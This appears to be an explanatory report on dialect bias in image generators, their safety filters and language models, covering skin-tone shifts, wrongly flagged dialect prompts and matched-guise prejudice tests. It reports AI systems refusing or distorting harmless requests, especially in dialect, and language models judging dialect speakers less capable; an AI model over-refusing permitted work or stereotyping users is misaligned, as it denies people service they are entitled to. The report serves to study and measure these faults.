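An automatic classifier rated every figure on the Monk Skin Tone Scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). Williams and colleagues preferred the Monk scale to the older Fitzpatrick scale, which distinguishes poorly between darker tones.

They summarised the ratings with Cramér's V, a measure of how strongly two sets of categories are associated. The calculation starts from a table of counts, here with a row for each dialect and a column for each skin tone. The chi-squared statistic, χ², measures how far the counts are from those we would expect if dialect made no difference. For n figures, r rows and k columns,

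V = √(χ² / (n × min(r − 1, k − 1))).

With two rows, the minimum is 1, so the formula reduces to √(χ² / n). V is 0 if the images for both dialects have the same mix of skin tones and 1 if they have no skin tone in common.

For an invented example with two skin-tone categories, suppose 36 of 100 people in the SAE pictures and 64 of 100 in the AAE pictures have dark skin. If dialect had no effect, we would expect 50 people in each cell of the table. Each of the four counts differs from 50 by 14, so χ² = 4 × 14² / 50 = 15.68 and V = √(15.68 / 200) = 0.28.

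V has no sign, so swapping the two rows would also give 0.28. It measures how much the mix of skin tones changed but not whether people became lighter or darker, which has to be read from the distributions themselves.

### What changed

Over all nine constructions, V was 0.272, which Williams and colleagues class as a moderate association, and the people in the AAE pictures were darker-skinned overall. The constructions differed greatly:

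| Construction | SAE wording | AAE wording | V | Skin tone in AAE pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Finna" | who is about to break | who finna break | 0.730 | Darker |
| Completive "done" (a finished action) | that climbed | that done climbed | 0.437 | Darker |
| Habitual "be" | who camps | who be camping | 0.410 | Darker |
| Null copula (no form of "to be") | who is real cute | who real cute | 0.247 | Darker |
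| "Ain't" | is not quite right | ain't quite right | 0.197 | Lighter |
| Quotative "all" (reported speech) | and says | and is all | 0.146 | No direction given |
| Negative concord (double negative) | won't ever end | won't never end | 0.144 | Darker |
| Double modal | should slow down | should ought to slow down | 0.139 | Lighter |
| Invariant "don't" | it doesn't look like | it don't look like | 0.105 | Text gives both directions |

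The smallest values deserve little weight. Sample size affects V somewhat, although Williams and colleagues chose it over a significance test because they regard it as unaffected. V cannot be negative, so random variation pushes it above zero, and more so in small samples. If dialect had no effect, V² would average about (r − 1)(k − 1) / (n − 1). Williams and colleagues do not report how many pairs each construction has. If the pairs were divided equally and each picture showed one figure, each construction would have about 1,619 figures, and chance alone would produce a V of about 0.07. The true chance level is probably higher, since pictures from the same prompt tend to resemble one another. The 0.105 for "don't" is therefore hard to distinguish from noise, while the values for "finna", "done" and "be" are far above the chance level.

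The same problem affects the separate results for men and women. For double modals and "don't", Williams and colleagues found that prompts about men shifted slightly towards darker skin, while the other prompts shifted towards lighter skin. The values for men were 0.136 and 0.149, but with a third as many pictures, the chance level is about 0.13, so the apparent reversal may be due to chance.

They also suggest that dialect affects the model's images of men less, because only four constructions had at least a moderate effect for men, compared with eight for women and seven for "a person". But "finna" and "done" had their largest effects on men, at 0.816 and 0.502, and the overall value was higher for men (0.288) than for "a person" (0.251).

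The separate results are more useful for testing whether skin tone changed only because dialect changed the proportion of men and women. Newer models do show a link between gender and skin tone. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), the prompts for which GPT Image 1.5 drew mostly men also produced almost exclusively very light skin. However, the DrawL prompts about "a man" or "a woman" fix the gender, and V was still 0.288 and 0.305, so a change in the proportion of men and women cannot account for the whole shift. DrawL's abstract also reports a shift in gender, but the paper contains no measurements of it.

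Some of the pairs change more than one thing. The published "finna" example also drops "is", so part of its effect may come from the missing verb. The "don't" example changes "they" to "she", which specifies a woman. "Finna" is also a distinctive word, so the model could have linked it with particular people, as it links a noun with an object. "Done" and "be" are common in every variety of English, so their results are better evidence that the model responds to grammar.

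Controls would have strengthened the experiment. Replacing "is about to" with "is going to", for example, would show how much an ordinary rewording changes the people depicted, and adding a grammatical mistake from no particular dialect would show whether odd wording alone darkens their skin. Prompts with "ain't" and double modals produced lighter skin, which is some evidence that odd wording alone does not darken it.

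### Testing the explanation for lighter skin

Williams and colleagues suggest that the model might associate these two exceptions, "ain't" and double modals, with lighter-skinned speakers. Both are also common in Ozark English, from an area of Arkansas and Missouri that is 90.8 percent non-Hispanic white, and in Southeastern American English, from an area that is about 60 percent non-Hispanic white. They add that the constructions with at least a moderate effect are not documented as pervasive in dialects with lighter-skinned speakers.

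Completive "done" is a clear counterexample. The appendix to DrawL lists it as common in both Ozark and Southeastern English, yet it darkened the skin of the people depicted. eWAVE, the atlas that Williams and colleagues used, rates it "pervasive or obligatory" in its entry for the Southeast (*Datapoint Southeast American enclave dialects/Completive/perfect done*). In Appalachian English, another variety with many white speakers, eWAVE gives double modals and completive "done" the same middle rating, although they shifted skin tone in opposite directions (*Datapoint Appalachian English/Double modals*; *Datapoint Appalachian English/Completive/perfect done*). "Ain't" fits the explanation better, since eWAVE gives it the top rating in Appalachian English.

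"Finna" is a less certain counterexample. The appendix also lists it for the Ozarks and the Southeast, but under a broader heading for new verbs of this type, so "finna" itself may be rare there.

The population figures are also weak evidence. A region that is 60 percent non-Hispanic white is about average for the United States, and regional averages do not show who uses a construction. Morin and Grieve (2024), in *The semantics, sociolinguistics, and origins of double modals in American English*, searched 8.9 billion words of American tweets and found 5,349 double modals. Across southeastern counties, nine of the ten most frequent traditional double modals were more common where African Americans made up a larger share of residents, and double modals were relatively uncommon in Appalachia. The correlation was strong for "might can" (0.51) and weak for "might should" (0.12). The published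 DrawL example, "should ought to", is not among the ten, so the prompts may contain double modals used by different groups.

The explanation therefore works for "ain't", fails for "done" and is doubtful for double modals. A better test would be to search the captions of a public image collection for each construction and record who appears in the accompanying pictures, because the model learned from those captions and the people who write a construction online may differ from those who say it.

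### Personalisation or stereotyping

Williams and colleagues offer two interpretations of the shift without choosing between them. One is that the shift is expected and possibly welcome. People often caption their pictures in the same informal language they use elsewhere online, so a model trained on such captions will associate a dialect with the people who write in it. An AAE speaker who describes "a person" then sees more people who look like their own community, without having to specify race. This may make the pictures more relatable and the system easier to trust. Removing only the sensitivity to dialect could leave that user with the same lighter-skinned people as everyone else.

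This argument assumes that the user wants to see someone like themselves, but the DrawL prompts describe other people. In "a person who finna break a house of legos," the grammar is the writer's, and nothing indicates how the person with the legos speaks or looks.

Under the opposing interpretation, if darker-skinned people become common only when a prompt is in dialect, the model is leaving them out of its default depiction of people. Williams and colleagues compare this to drawing a Black doctor only when a Black person asks. This kind of personalisation also fails many of the users it is supposed to help. The lead author, like many Black Americans, switches between AAE and SAE. When writing a prompt in SAE, he would have to change how he writes or specify skin tone to get images of darker-skinned people.

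The link between dialect and skin tone can also spread stereotypes, because anyone can imitate a dialect. A user who writes a mocking prompt in imitation AAE is more likely to get an image that mocks a darker-skinned person. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, 16 of 19 language models rated AAE speakers as less intelligent and more likely to be poor than SAE speakers. DrawL measured only skin tone, so it cannot show whether Stable Diffusion also changed people's clothes, homes or jobs.

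The case for personalisation would be stronger if SAE prompts already produced a realistic range of people, but DrawL does not compare the pictures with any population. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*. They used surnames and places as indirect signs of race, classified the people in the pictures and compared the results with public demographic data. Of the models they tested, Imagen 4 Fast produced the most people classified as white and had the largest disparity for Black people. Applying the same method to SAE and AAE prompts would show which dialect's pictures differ more from the population.

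### Limits of the evidence

The AAE prompts in DrawL reflect the dialect that one person, the lead author, learned, and he notes that it may differ from AAE in other parts of the country. Other speakers might find some of the sentences unnatural, and Williams and colleagues do not report having a second speaker check them.

They also do not report how accurately their classifier rated generated pictures. Maurya, Shukla and Panat (2026), who studied how words about occupation and income affect skin tone, first tested three vision-language models and 60 human annotators on the Monk scale. Such a check matters because a classifier responds to the colours in the picture, which depend on more than the person's skin. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* notes that blush and contouring alter measured skin tone, and a darker scene could have a similar effect. If AAE prompts produced more night scenes,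 the classifier might rate people's skin as darker even if the model depicted the same kinds of people. An error that affected both sets of pictures equally would be less serious.

The age of the model is a larger limitation, because skin tone can change considerably between versions of the same generator. *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones* (2025) found that people with stigmatised identities had skin that was 21 percent darker in Stable Diffusion XL than in version 1.5, and skin tones that were 30 percent harder to tell apart. A result from version 1.4 may therefore not apply even to later versions of Stable Diffusion, although the study did not test dialect.

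### The brinjal seller

A dialect word may have a similar effect. Zhou and colleagues noticed that FLUX.1 dev drew more upscale and decorated surroundings for "A man selling eggplant" than for "A man selling brinjal", and that the people in the brinjal pictures had darker skin. They based this on example pictures, without counts or ratings, and call for a systematic study.

FLUX.1 dev did not draw eggplants for "brinjal", so if the observation holds up, the model may have learned to associate the word with the people who use it without learning what it means. Or it may draw a plainer stall whenever the word for what a man is selling is unfamiliar. Replacing "brinjal" with an invented word would help separate these explanations. An Indian English speaker might well expect an Indian seller, but the name of a vegetable is no reason to make the seller's surroundings poorer.

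### Repeating the test

No one appears to have repeated DrawL on another model. The closest later studies, such as the one by Mucher and colleagues, use indirect cues other than dialect. Williams and colleagues' prompt pairs are public, so a tester could run them on a current open model and add control prompts, more AAE speakers and human ratings of people and settings. On a commercial service that rewrites prompts, the tester would also need to save the rewritten versions, because the rewriting could add a description of the person.

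## How safety filters treat dialect prompts

A safety filter can refuse a request or alter the picture, whether or not the image generator knows the dialect word, so testing the generator alone misses part of the gap. In a hypothetical example, a generator's pictures average 80 for SAE prompts and 60 for dialect prompts, a drop of 25 percent. If the service also refuses 2 percent of the SAE prompts and 10 percent of the dialect prompts, and each refusal scores zero, the averages become 78.4 and 54, and the drop grows to 31 percent.

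Image services refuse many harmless requests even when the prompts contain no dialect. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested five systems on prompts that sound risky but are harmless, such as a request for a Minecraft scene with destructive fireworks. DALL-E 3 refused 18.5 percent of them through its programming interface and 51.7 percent on the ChatGPT website. Ordinary users would see lower rates, because the study kept only prompts that another model often refused. It did not test dialect, but it attributes some refusals to systems reacting to sensitive keywords regardless of context.

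Text moderation has a similar problem with dialect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews studies of social media in which classifiers labelled AAE as offensive up to twice as often as other English. The human labels used for training were part of the cause. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when researchers told them which dialect it was probably written in.

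### Wrong flags on harmless prompts

Kim and colleagues looked for the same effect in image generation. They took 2,400 harmless captions from MS-COCO, 400 in each of six categories such as food, animals and vehicles. GPT-5.4 expanded each caption into an SAE prompt of under 60 words, then translated that prompt into five dialects.

Three text filters screened every version of the prompts. NSFW-T is a small open-source classifier that scores each prompt from 0 to 1, with a flagging threshold of 0.5. Latent Guard compares the prompt's embedding with those of a list of harmful concepts. The third filter was OpenAI's moderation service. All the prompts were harmless, so every flag was a mistake.

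| Variety | Wrongly flagged by NSFW-T | Wrongly flagged by Latent Guard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAE | 15.58% | 3.79% |
| AAE | 32.37% | 8.08% |
| ChE | 43.75% | 2.83% |
| SgE | 21.29% | 8.62% |
| InE | 15.70% | 1.29% |
| Jamaican English | 8.04% | 6.46% |

OpenAI's service flagged between two and six of the 2,400 prompts in each variety, so it showed no dialect effect on harmless prompts.

NSFW-T flagged AAE prompts twice as often as SAE prompts, and ChE prompts almost three times as often. It flagged Indian English prompts about as often as SAE prompts, and Jamaican English prompts half as often. Sabadin and colleagues warn that if a tester reports only wrong flags, the language a filter handles worst can look the most fairly treated. This does not explain the lower rate for Jamaican English, because NSFW-T caught harmful Jamaican English prompts slightly more often than harmful SAE prompts.

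Since the effect differs so much between dialects, NSFW-T probably reacts to something that only some of the translations contain, and casual wording is a likely candidate. The SAE prompt "modern passenger train at station platform, headlights and interior lights glowing, dusk ambience" scored 0.15. Its ChE translation, with "headlights and inside lights all glowing and stuff", scored 0.93. Nothing in that phrase is particular to Chicano English. Li's *Fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa-base for NSFW Classification* describes training the filter on 14,317 Reddit posts to detect text considered "inappropriate and unprofessional", so it may flag an informal tone as well as harmful content.

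Kim and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to write the SAE versions as dense, comma-separated keywords with photographic terms, while the published translations are often chattier. The two versions therefore differ in style as well as dialect, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Adding a casual SAE version of each prompt would show how much of the increase comes from tone alone.

NSFW-T is also a weak filter, since it wrongly flagged about one in six ordinary scenes described in SAE. Its results show what can go wrong, but they are a poor guide to how often a better filter would make the same mistake.

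### The typo control

A filter might flag dialect simply because any unusual text confuses it. To test this, Kim and colleagues compared each dialect prompt with a misspelled SAE prompt:

1. They measured the CLIP similarity between the SAE prompt and its dialect translation, which might be 0.61.
2. Software added random typing errors to the SAE prompt by replacing, deleting or swapping letters.
3. The software measured how similar the misspelled prompt was to the original. If the similarity was still above 0.61, it added more errors, and if the similarity was below 0.61, it used fewer. It aimed to get within 0.005 of the target.
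4. They ran the filter on the misspelled prompt and compared the result with the one for the dialect prompt.

They repeated this with five different sets of random errors. For NSFW-T, misspelling changed the rate of wrong flags by less than half a point for every dialect, while translation into ChE raised it by 28 points and translation into AAE by 17. The five misspelled versions of the train prompt scored between 0.05 and 0.16, about the same as the original or lower. This rules out the explanation that NSFW-T flags any prompt that far from the original in CLIP's embedding space.

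Latent Guard gave a different result on harmless prompts, where typing errors raised its false positive rate by 2.5 to 5.2 points, often more than dialect did. For AAE, the increase was 4.3 points with dialect and 3.1 points with typing errors, so most of the dialect effect could be a general sensitivity to unusual text. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) describes a guard for Bengali chatbots that seems to have a similar weakness. Chatbots using it refused 61 to 73 percent of acceptable prompts in dialect or colloquial Bengali, and some refused more than 40 percent of those with noisy text.

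The control matches prompts by CLIP distance, but NSFW-T is built on a different network, DistilBERT, which may represent the same changes as larger or smaller. The misspelled prompts also keep the keyword style of the originals, so the control cannot separate the effect of dialect from that of casual tone.

### Altered pictures

PromptGuard and Safe Latent Diffusion let the prompt through but change how the system draws it. Kim and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate an image from each harmless prompt with and without these safeguards, starting from the same noise. They used CLIP to measure how well each image matched the SAE prompt, and counted an image as distorted if the safeguard lowered the similarity by more than 0.1. That is a large drop, since these similarities usually lie between 0 and 0.4.

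| Variety | Distorted by PromptGuard | Distorted by Safe Latent Diffusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAE | 20.2% | 1.0% |
| AAE | 43.6% | 0.6% |
| ChE | 49.8% | 0.4% |
| SgE | 42.1% | 0.9% |
| InE | 39.7% | 0.5% |
| Jamaican English | 47.2% | 0.7% |

PromptGuard distorted a larger share of images from dialect prompts than from SAE prompts, by up to 30 percentage points. It affected Indian English almost as much as the other dialects, whereas NSFW-T treated Indian English like SAE. Testing one safeguard therefore cannot show which dialects another will affect.

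It is unclear why dialect interferes with PromptGuard. Its safety instruction is a learned "pseudoword" (*PromptGuard*, 2025). This may work less predictably alongside wording unlike the prompts used to develop it, but Kim and colleagues did not test this explanation. The encoded prompt alone cannot be the cause, because Safe Latent Diffusion uses the same text encoder but distorted very few pictures.

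Safe Latent Diffusion treated the dialects more evenly but provided much less protection. Depending on the classifier and the set of prompts, it left roughly 60 to 85 percent of unsafe SAE pictures unsafe, compared with 7 to 14 percent for PromptGuard. Because it rarely changed a picture, it had few opportunities to treat dialects differently. Cheng and colleagues found a similar trade-off, in which image systems that handled harmful requests more safely also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

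The measure of distortion is rough, because a new style or layout can lower the similarity even when the picture still shows the requested scene, and no human raters checked the pictures. But the gap does not depend on the exact cut-off. When Kim and colleagues counted only drops in similarity of more than 0.2, the share of pictures that PromptGuard distorted was still 4 to 7 percentage points higher for every dialect.

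### Retraining a filter on dialect

Some filters are also worse at blocking harmful prompts in dialect, so making a filter less sensitive would reduce wrong flags but weaken protection. Training it on more dialect text could avoid that trade-off.

Kim and colleagues tried this by training DistilBERT, the network behind NSFW-T, on their own harmful and harmless prompts. They varied the share of SAE prompts while keeping the total number of prompts fixed. The table shows the gap between a dialect's rate of wrong flags and the SAE rate, averaged over the five dialects and ten training runs.

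| Share of SAE in the training data | Training method | Average gap in wrong flags |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | Ordinary | 11.47 points |
| 99.5% | Ordinary | 5.24 points |
| 99.5% | Balanced sampling | 3.00 points |
| 99% | Ordinary | 0.12 points |
| One sixth | Ordinary | 0.00 points |

A training set with equal shares of all six varieties removed the gap. Balanced sampling works with the existing unequal data but draws examples from each variety equally often, so the few dialect prompts repeat often. When the data was 99.5 percent SAE, it cut the gap by 43 percent, but results varied so much between runs that the reduction could be due to chance. Giving extra weight to whichever group the filter handled worst brought the gap down only slightly further, to 2.93 points.

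The gap was substantial only when SAE made up more than 99 percent of the training data. That threshold depends on the experiment. The training set had about 4,150 prompts, so 1 percent of it was around 42 dialect prompts, or about eight per dialect. If eight examples are enough to teach a filter a dialect, either the gap is very easy to fix or the test is too easy.

The test was probably too easy. The harmful prompts came from a different collection than the harmless ones, and the published examples are mostly written as sentences, while the harmless SAE prompts are keyword lists. A filter trained only on SAE could learn to tell lists from sentences without judging the content. It would then flag harmless prompts whenever translation made a list more like a sentence, and a few dialect examples would be enough to correct it. This would explain why the filter trained on equal shares was almost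 100 percent accurate. Kim and colleagues made sure that no prompt appeared in both the training and test data, but this does not prevent the problem if both sets have the same difference in format.

The experiment still shows that a lack of dialect in the training data can cause a filter to flag prompts wrongly. It is less certain that this caused NSFW-T's errors, because that filter was trained on Reddit posts.

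### What "largely dialect-agnostic" means

Kim and colleagues call the image generator itself "largely dialect-agnostic", meaning that dialect does not make its pictures more toxic. Without safeguards, switching to dialect changed the average toxicity scores from two image classifiers by less than 2 points, on scales where one type of harm can contribute up to 100. The term does not cover how well the pictures match the prompt. When Zhou and colleagues tested the same model on short prompts, a dialect word lowered its VQAScore, a measure of that match, by 27 percent.

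Kim and colleagues also found a CLIP similarity of 0.86 to 0.91 between pictures from the harmless SAE and dialect prompts, compared with 0.65 between pictures from different SAE prompts in the same category. This suggests that the model usually drew much the same scene for both dialects. But the published translations keep most of the important nouns, such as "train" and "skateboard", whereas the DialectGen prompts replace the word that matters most to the picture.

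### Translated prompts and commercial services

Kim and colleagues checked the translations without native speakers, by having Gemini 2.5 Pro translate them back into SAE and an automatic evaluator compare the results with the originals. The evaluator rated the content as the same for 93 percent of the harmless ChE prompts and at least 97 percent of those in the other dialects. Changes in meaning therefore seem too rare to explain a 28-point rise in wrong flags for ChE.

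A translation can keep a prompt's meaning and still sound unnatural. If GPT-5.4 uses more slang than real speakers do, the study may overstate how many wrong flags those speakers would get. The evidence on model-written AAE is mixed. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), Black American participants generally rated it at least as highly as human-written AAE, including on whether it sounded like something a Black American might say. But *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models writing in the dialect relied on stereotypes about how African Americans grew up. Both papers concern AAE, so they do not show whether the ChE prompts, which had the most wrong flags, sound natural.

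OpenAI's moderation service is the study's closest substitute for a commercial image service. Its results on harmless prompts are encouraging, but OpenAI's image tools also have other checks. In its system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI reports safety results by type of content, not by dialect. It designed every prompt in that evaluation to produce forbidden pictures, so the results do not show how often the service refuses harmless requests in any variety of English.

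An outside tester could check whether the service refuses dialect prompts more often by sending it harmless matched pairs and counting the refusals. If refusals are as rare as flags were for OpenAI's moderation service, the test would need many prompts. Even with 2,400 pairs, a difference between five refusals in SAE and ten in a dialect could easily be due to chance.

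## Whether the gap amounts to dialect bias

Whether the gap counts as dialect bias depends on what "bias" means. It can mean that a model works less well for one variety of English than for another, that it has learned a prejudice against the people who speak that variety, or that its use leaves those people worse off. The matched-pair tests show bias in the first sense. There is little evidence that image generators are prejudiced, and the image studies did not measure whether dialect speakers are worse off in practice.

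### What each claim needs

The claim that a model serves speakers of different dialects unequally is about performance, so it doesn't depend on the cause of the gap. Supporting it requires showing that prompts with the same meaning consistently score lower in one dialect, as Zhou and colleagues found.

A model has learned prejudice if dialect alone leads it to treat a speaker as, for example, less honest or less capable. To test this, researchers give a model the same content in two dialects and compare how it describes or depicts the speaker. Failing to draw an eggplant when the prompt says "brinjal" is not evidence of prejudice, because it doesn't show how the model treats people who use that word. A model could also draw every brinjal correctly and still show prejudice by placing the seller in a poorer street than it would if the prompt said "eggplant".

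Discrimination in effect is about outcomes, and it can occur without prejudice in the model or its developers. Showing it requires knowing who uses the system, how often they write in dialect and how the failures affect them.

### British English as a comparison

Image models handle British words much better than Indian ones, so they don't do badly with everything that isn't American. Changing one word in a short prompt lowers a model's score by 4 to 11 percent if the new word is British and by 27 to 47 percent if it is Indian. gpt-image-1 scored 88.4 on the British prompts, which is five points below its score on their SAE versions but level with its scores on the SAE prompts in the African American, Chicano and Singaporean sets.

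The size of the gap therefore seems to depend more on how well the training data covers a variety than on its distance from SAE. But British English is also prestigious, which is probably one reason why so much of it is in the data, and a single variety isn't enough to separate the effects of prestige and coverage. Testing regional British words, such as "bairn" (child, in Scotland and northern England), would help. If models failed on many of them, it would show that a variety can be badly served even when most of its speakers are white and live in a rich country.

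British speakers also do well in some tests that don't depend on vocabulary. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports on a University of Washington study of Google and OpenAI models, in which speakers from China and Nigeria received lower scores than those from the United States and Britain, although they all read the same script. Differences in vocabulary can't explain that result, although the models may have recognised some accents less accurately. The small British gap in image generation is evidence about the likely cause of the gap there, but it does not rule out prejudice elsewhere.

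### Slang and loanwords

One objection is that many of the test words are slang or loanwords, so a model's failure on them shows little about dialect. "Whip" and "kicks" are slang. "Ang pow" comes from Hokkien, "sotong" from Malay and "carnal" from Mexican Spanish.

The objection is weak for loanwords. SAE borrowed "patio" from Spanish, and few people would excuse an image model that couldn't draw one. The objection is stronger for slang. Many AAE speakers may never call a car a "whip", so a low score on that word doesn't show that the model serves them badly. Informality alone doesn't seem to cause the failures, however, since the British set includes informal words such as "loo" and still has a small gap.

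A tester could label each word as slang, a loanword or ordinary vocabulary and report the performance drop for each group. If slang accounted for most of the AAE gap, it would be more accurate to say the model fails on some AAE slang than on AAE as a whole.

### Switching to SAE

Another objection, that dialect speakers can simply use the SAE word, assumes that they know that word and can tell which word caused the problem. Many do switch between varieties, but someone in Chennai who asks for a man selling brinjal and gets a man selling tomatoes receives no error message. They may conclude that the model is generally poor at drawing vegetables and not realize that the word "brinjal" caused the error.

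The burden could also fall on very many people. According to *DialectLLM*, more than 80 percent of the world's 1.6 billion English speakers, or at least 1.28 billion people, do not use SAE. That figure includes British speakers, who would seldom need to switch.

Research on voice assistants gives some idea of the burden on users. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which older Black adults sometimes changed how they spoke when they used an assistant. In another, the assistants implicitly encouraged multilingual users to keep to one language. In a third, a speech recognition user said, "I modify the way I talk to get a clear and concise response". Some users from marginalised groups left information out of their requests because they expected the assistant to lack the cultural knowledge to understand it.

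These findings only partly apply to image prompts, because pronunciation doesn't affect a typed prompt and changing a word is easier than changing an accent. But users could avoid some requests just as often. Someone who expects a poor picture of a family ceremony may never ask for one, and alignment scores don't reflect this because they cover only the prompts people write.

The image studies do not show how often people write prompts in dialect, because none of their test prompts came from dialect speakers' own requests.

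The practical size of the gap could vary considerably with how often users include dialect words in their prompts, and this information is missing. If a dialect word lowered a picture's score by 25 percent, for example, the average loss would be 0.5 percent for a user who includes such words in 2 percent of prompts and 7.5 percent for one who includes them in 30 percent.

A log of real prompts would help but could understate the problem, because people who have learned that dialect words don't work will have stopped using them. A better study would ask dialect speakers to describe the same scene twice, once in a message to a friend and once in a prompt for an image generator. The difference between the two would show how much they switch to standard English when writing prompts.

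### The missing control for rare words

Image models may fail on any rare word, whatever variety of English it comes from. There is some evidence for this, since they also failed on "thorn apple" and "bank swallow", which are standard names. Even if rarity explains the whole gap, the service is still unequal, because a word that is rare in the training data can be an everyday word for the person typing it. But it would then be misleading to suggest that the model penalises dialect as such.

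The test that would settle this is missing from DialectGen. It would compare each dialect word with an SAE word that has the same meaning and is equally rare in captions. For the Indian English "dai", meaning midwife, the control could be "accoucheuse", an uncommon word for a midwife found in standard dictionaries. The tester would generate pictures for "midwife", "dai" and "accoucheuse" and score them all against the prompt with "midwife". The total gap then splits into two parts:

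common SAE − dialect = (common SAE − rare SAE) + (rare SAE − dialect).

The first bracket is the drop in score from using a rare word, and the second is any further drop from using a dialect word. If the average scores were 80 for common SAE words, 52 for rare SAE words and 48 for dialect words, rarity would account for 28 points of the 32-point gap and dialect for the other 4.

| Result | What it would suggest |
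| --- | --- |
| Rare SAE words score about the same as dialect words | Rarity explains the gap |
| Rare SAE words score clearly higher | Something else about the dialect words makes them harder |
| Rare SAE words score clearly lower | Models handle dialect words better than their rarity predicts |

Even if rare SAE words scored higher, this would not prove prejudice. Standard words may appear in more informative captions, or a prompt rewriter may recognise "accoucheuse" but treat "dai" as a misspelling. Further tests would have to separate these causes.

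Dialect words that also have a competing meaning need their own control. "Whip" is a common word with a rare dialect sense, "car", so its SAE match should also be a common word with a rare sense. "Machine", an old-fashioned word for a car, might work. Finding enough controls would be difficult because few everyday objects have several rare standard names. The typing errors in Kim and colleagues' filter study are not a substitute, since a misspelled common word differs from a rare word with its own meaning.

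### Prejudice in language models

Researchers have tested language models for prejudice much more directly. They adapted the matched guise technique, a method from the 1960s in which people hear the same speaker say the same thing in different accents and rate each recording. A language model receives matched texts instead, and the researchers compare how strongly it associates each version with adjectives such as "reliable". For an adjective a, one way to write the comparison is

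association(a) = log [P(a | dialect text) / P(a | SAE text)],

where P is the probability that the model gives to the adjective as a description of the writer. A positive value means that the model links the adjective more with the dialect. If "unstable" has a probability of 0.02 after the dialect text and 0.01 after the SAE text, the ratio is 2 and the logarithm is positive.

The best-known study is a 2024 *Nature* paper by Valentin Hofmann, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Dan Jurafsky and Sharese King. They found covert racism against AAE speakers in models including GPT-2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, RoBERTa and T5, according to Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI*. The models linked AAE with negative traits and were more likely to suggest less prestigious jobs for its speakers, even though they described African Americans more favourably when the prompt named the group. UChicago News' *AI is biased against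 speakers of African American English, study finds* reports that human monitoring had reduced the overt racism but not the dialect bias.

Those models are now old, but newer studies have found similar associations, including the 2026 study in which 16 of 19 models rated AAE speakers as less intelligent. Prejudice against a dialect also doesn't depend on race. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025), every model tested linked speakers of dialects such as Bavarian with negative adjectives and showed the same bias in its decisions. The bias increased more when the prompt stated that someone spoke a dialect than when it presented text written in the dialect, whereas earlier work had found little bias when a prompt named a demographic group.

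A Dalhousie University study, described in Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), examines whether race or social prestige drives these judgements. Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji wrote 260 groups of sentences in SAE, African American Vernacular English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Ten open-weight language models then judged the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour and roommate, producing more than half a million scores. The models associated different varieties with different stereotypes.

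Comparing only SAE with AAE can't separate the effects of race and prestige, because the two varieties differ in both. Nigerian Standard English helps because it is a standard variety whose speakers are mostly Black. If a model rated both Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin poorly, race or nationality would be a likely reason. If it rated only Pidgin poorly, prestige would be more likely.

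In an interview with Smith (2026), *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, Abdullah explained that this bias lies in the probabilities a model gives to words, so ordinary tests of its finished text will not catch it. Measuring these probabilities is therefore a more sensitive method, but a difference in them does not by itself show that a model would reject a tenant.

Language models also perform worse on non-standard English. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice questions in non-standard varieties and found that accuracy fell by up to 20 percent. Some grammatical rules reduced accuracy much more than others. Grammar therefore seems to matter more when a model answers questions than when it generates images, though the two tests used different measures.

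### What applies to images

An image generator usually receives a description of a scene, not a question about the person who wrote it. The language-model results therefore do not show that image generators are biased against people who type "brinjal", or that such bias causes them to leave out the eggplants. A generator may leave them out because it has not learned the word.

Other parts of the system could still introduce prejudice into the image. For example, a language model that rewrites prompts might add worn clothes or a run-down street to a request written in dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* raises a related concern, because the six open-weight models it tested favored SAE continuations even when the preceding text was in AAE. However, this preference is for a form of language and does not show how the models would describe AAE speakers.

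The matched guise technique would be easy to adapt. A tester could ask for "a photo of the person who wrote this message", followed by the same message in SAE or a dialect. Raters who had not seen the message could judge the person's apparent job, wealth and mood, and the condition of their home. Including Nigerian Standard English would again help separate race from prestige. DrawL comes closest to this test, but its prompts described other people and it measured only skin tone.

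### Which harms have been shown

Williams and colleagues use a classification with five kinds of harm. Three of them fit the dialect gap most closely:

| Harm | Shown in image tests | Inferred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality of service | More wrong pictures, and more wrong flags from some filters | Extra work for users who have to switch |
| Representation | A change in skin tone in one early model | Stereotyped or demeaning pictures of dialect speakers |
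| Lost opportunity | None | Lost work, sales or income |

The evidence is strongest that speakers of non-standard dialects get a lower quality of service, at least on test prompts. It is reasonable to infer from voice assistants that these speakers also have to do extra work, but the image studies did not measure this.

There is strong evidence that skin tone changes in Stable Diffusion 1.4, but the meaning of the change is disputed. Representational harm also includes erasing signs of a group's identity. SmarterArticles' *Kindly Do the Needful* (2026) describes a study in which language models rewrote text written in Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English. Across 22,350 outputs, the models removed an average of 10.26 percent of the cultural markers, ranging from 3.5 percent for Qwen3-8B to 20.5 percent for Mistral-7B. A reader would notice a missing polite phrase in a letter, but losing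 a cultural marker from an image prompt matters only if the picture changes, for example if a Singaporean "ang pow" becomes a plain red package.

Lost opportunity is the least certain. A shop owner who pays for each picture might spend more to get a usable advertisement, but none of the image studies measured such losses. The housing evidence concerns human decisions. In the telephone studies that Abdullah described to Smith, landlords offered callers who sounded Black fewer viewings and less information, often before asking about their income. The Dalhousie experiment suggests that language models could repeat this pattern in tenant screening, but it did not follow real applications.

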